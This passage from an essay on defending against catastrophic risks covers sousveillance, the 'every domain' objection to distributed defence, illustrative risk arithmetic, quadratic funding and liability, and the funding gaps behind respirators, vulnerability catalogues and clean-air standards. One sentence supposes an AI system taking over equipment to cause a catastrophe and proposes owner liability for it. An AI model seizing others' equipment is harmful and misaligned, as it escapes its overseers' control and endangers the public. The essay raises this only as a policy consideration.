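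Cameras don't always change behaviour, however. In Washington, DC, researchers randomly assigned body cameras to some of more than 2,000 police officers and found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints. The police kept the recordings, so this was not a test of sousveillance, but it shows that recording doesn't necessarily prevent abuse. According to work from the Foresight Institute, even if everyone could see the same recordings, a government could afford to analyse billions of hours of them and a citizen could not. The recordings would also reveal secrets that people could use for blackmail.

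Sousveillance would miss much of the preparation for mass destruction, which would take place indoors. Extending sousveillance into homes and laboratories would let neighbours notice someone growing a pathogen, but it would also expose everyone's private life and show other attackers how to do the same. Sousveillance is more promising as a check on an authority. Outsiders could inspect how often a DNA screening system refuses orders and whether officials have added unrelated sequences to its list, without seeing any customer's designs.

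### One domain without a defence

Barnett and Scher object that distributed defence has to work in every area where someone could cause a catastrophe, which they consider a very strong requirement. If software, power grids and water supplies are all secure but an engineered disease can still kill billions, the strategy has failed. Even if each of five areas has an independent 90 per cent chance of getting an adequate defence in time, the chance that all five do is 59 per cent.

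Nielsen describes the worst case as a "dominant" recipe for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what other technologies existed. His example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he thinks is implausible. A more plausible example, in his view, is self-replicating machines that are easy to create and hard to stop. The only protection against such a technology may be to prevent people from developing it.

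The objection rules out relying on defence alone, but a partial defence can still greatly reduce the risk. Suppose we expect three catastrophic attempts, one in each of three areas, and defences stop 99 per cent of attempts in two of them. If the attackers stay in their own areas, the risk of catastrophe falls from 95 to 64 per cent. If they all move to the undefended area, it stays at 95 per cent. Real attackers would probably fall in between, since a skilled hacker can't easily become a virologist. If an authority could also stop 90 per cent of attempts in the third area, the risk would be 11 per cent if no attackers switched areas and 26 per cent if they all did. Defence therefore leaves fewer areas where control is necessary. Barnett and Scher themselves suggest combining it with strong controls on the supply of dangerous technologies, which they say would need much more government involvement.

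A defence also has to be ready in time. Clancy argues that large groups usually gain new capabilities first, which would give people time to build defences, and companies can gain more time by restricting AI models. This time is useful only if the defensive work is funded.

### What still needs central money or rules

The owner of a defence gets only part of its benefit. A company that cleans the air in its office saves some sick pay, but most of the people its workers would otherwise have infected are their families and strangers. Suppose a system costs $50 per worker per year and saves the company $30 and everyone else $100. The system is well worth having, but the company won't buy it. Buterin acknowledges the related problem that avoiding central points of control rules out many ways a business could make money.

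One of Buterin's answers is quadratic funding, in which a common fund adds more to private donations when more people give. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so a hundred people who give $1 each raise $10,000, while a single donor of $100 raises only $100. Many people can then decide what to support, but somebody still has to supply the other $9,900. Buterin also admits that the method can turn into a popularity contest, in which obscure but essential work gets nothing. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Liability would give banks and hospitals a good reason to install security fixes, but a hospital with no money might still be unable to afford the technicians.

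Public funding is not reliable either. The American government distributed about 85 million N95 respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and mostly did not replace them. When Covid arrived, it had about 12 million, while officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion masks. In April 2025, the American contract that funds the main public catalogue of software flaws, which defenders around the world use, came within a day of expiring. The engineering society ASHRAE published a detailed standard for clean air in 2023, but it is voluntary unless a government writes it into law.

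| Defence | What separate owners can do | What needs central money or rules |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Find flaws and install repairs | A shared catalogue of flaws, and help for organisations that can't keep up |
| Clean air | Install filters, ventilation and lamps | Building standards and large trials |
| Protective equipment | Buy respirators and learn to use them | Stockpiles, and factories that can expand quickly |
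| Detection | Sample local sewage and sequence what is in it | Steady funding and data that countries share |
| Active shields | Run and inspect the components | One set of rules about what counts as an attack |

In every row except the last, the government's job is mostly to pay for things, set standards and share information. If it does this badly or stops, people will be less safe. But it can't use a stock of respirators to find its critics, so voters can let it buy as many as it likes without having to trust future governments.
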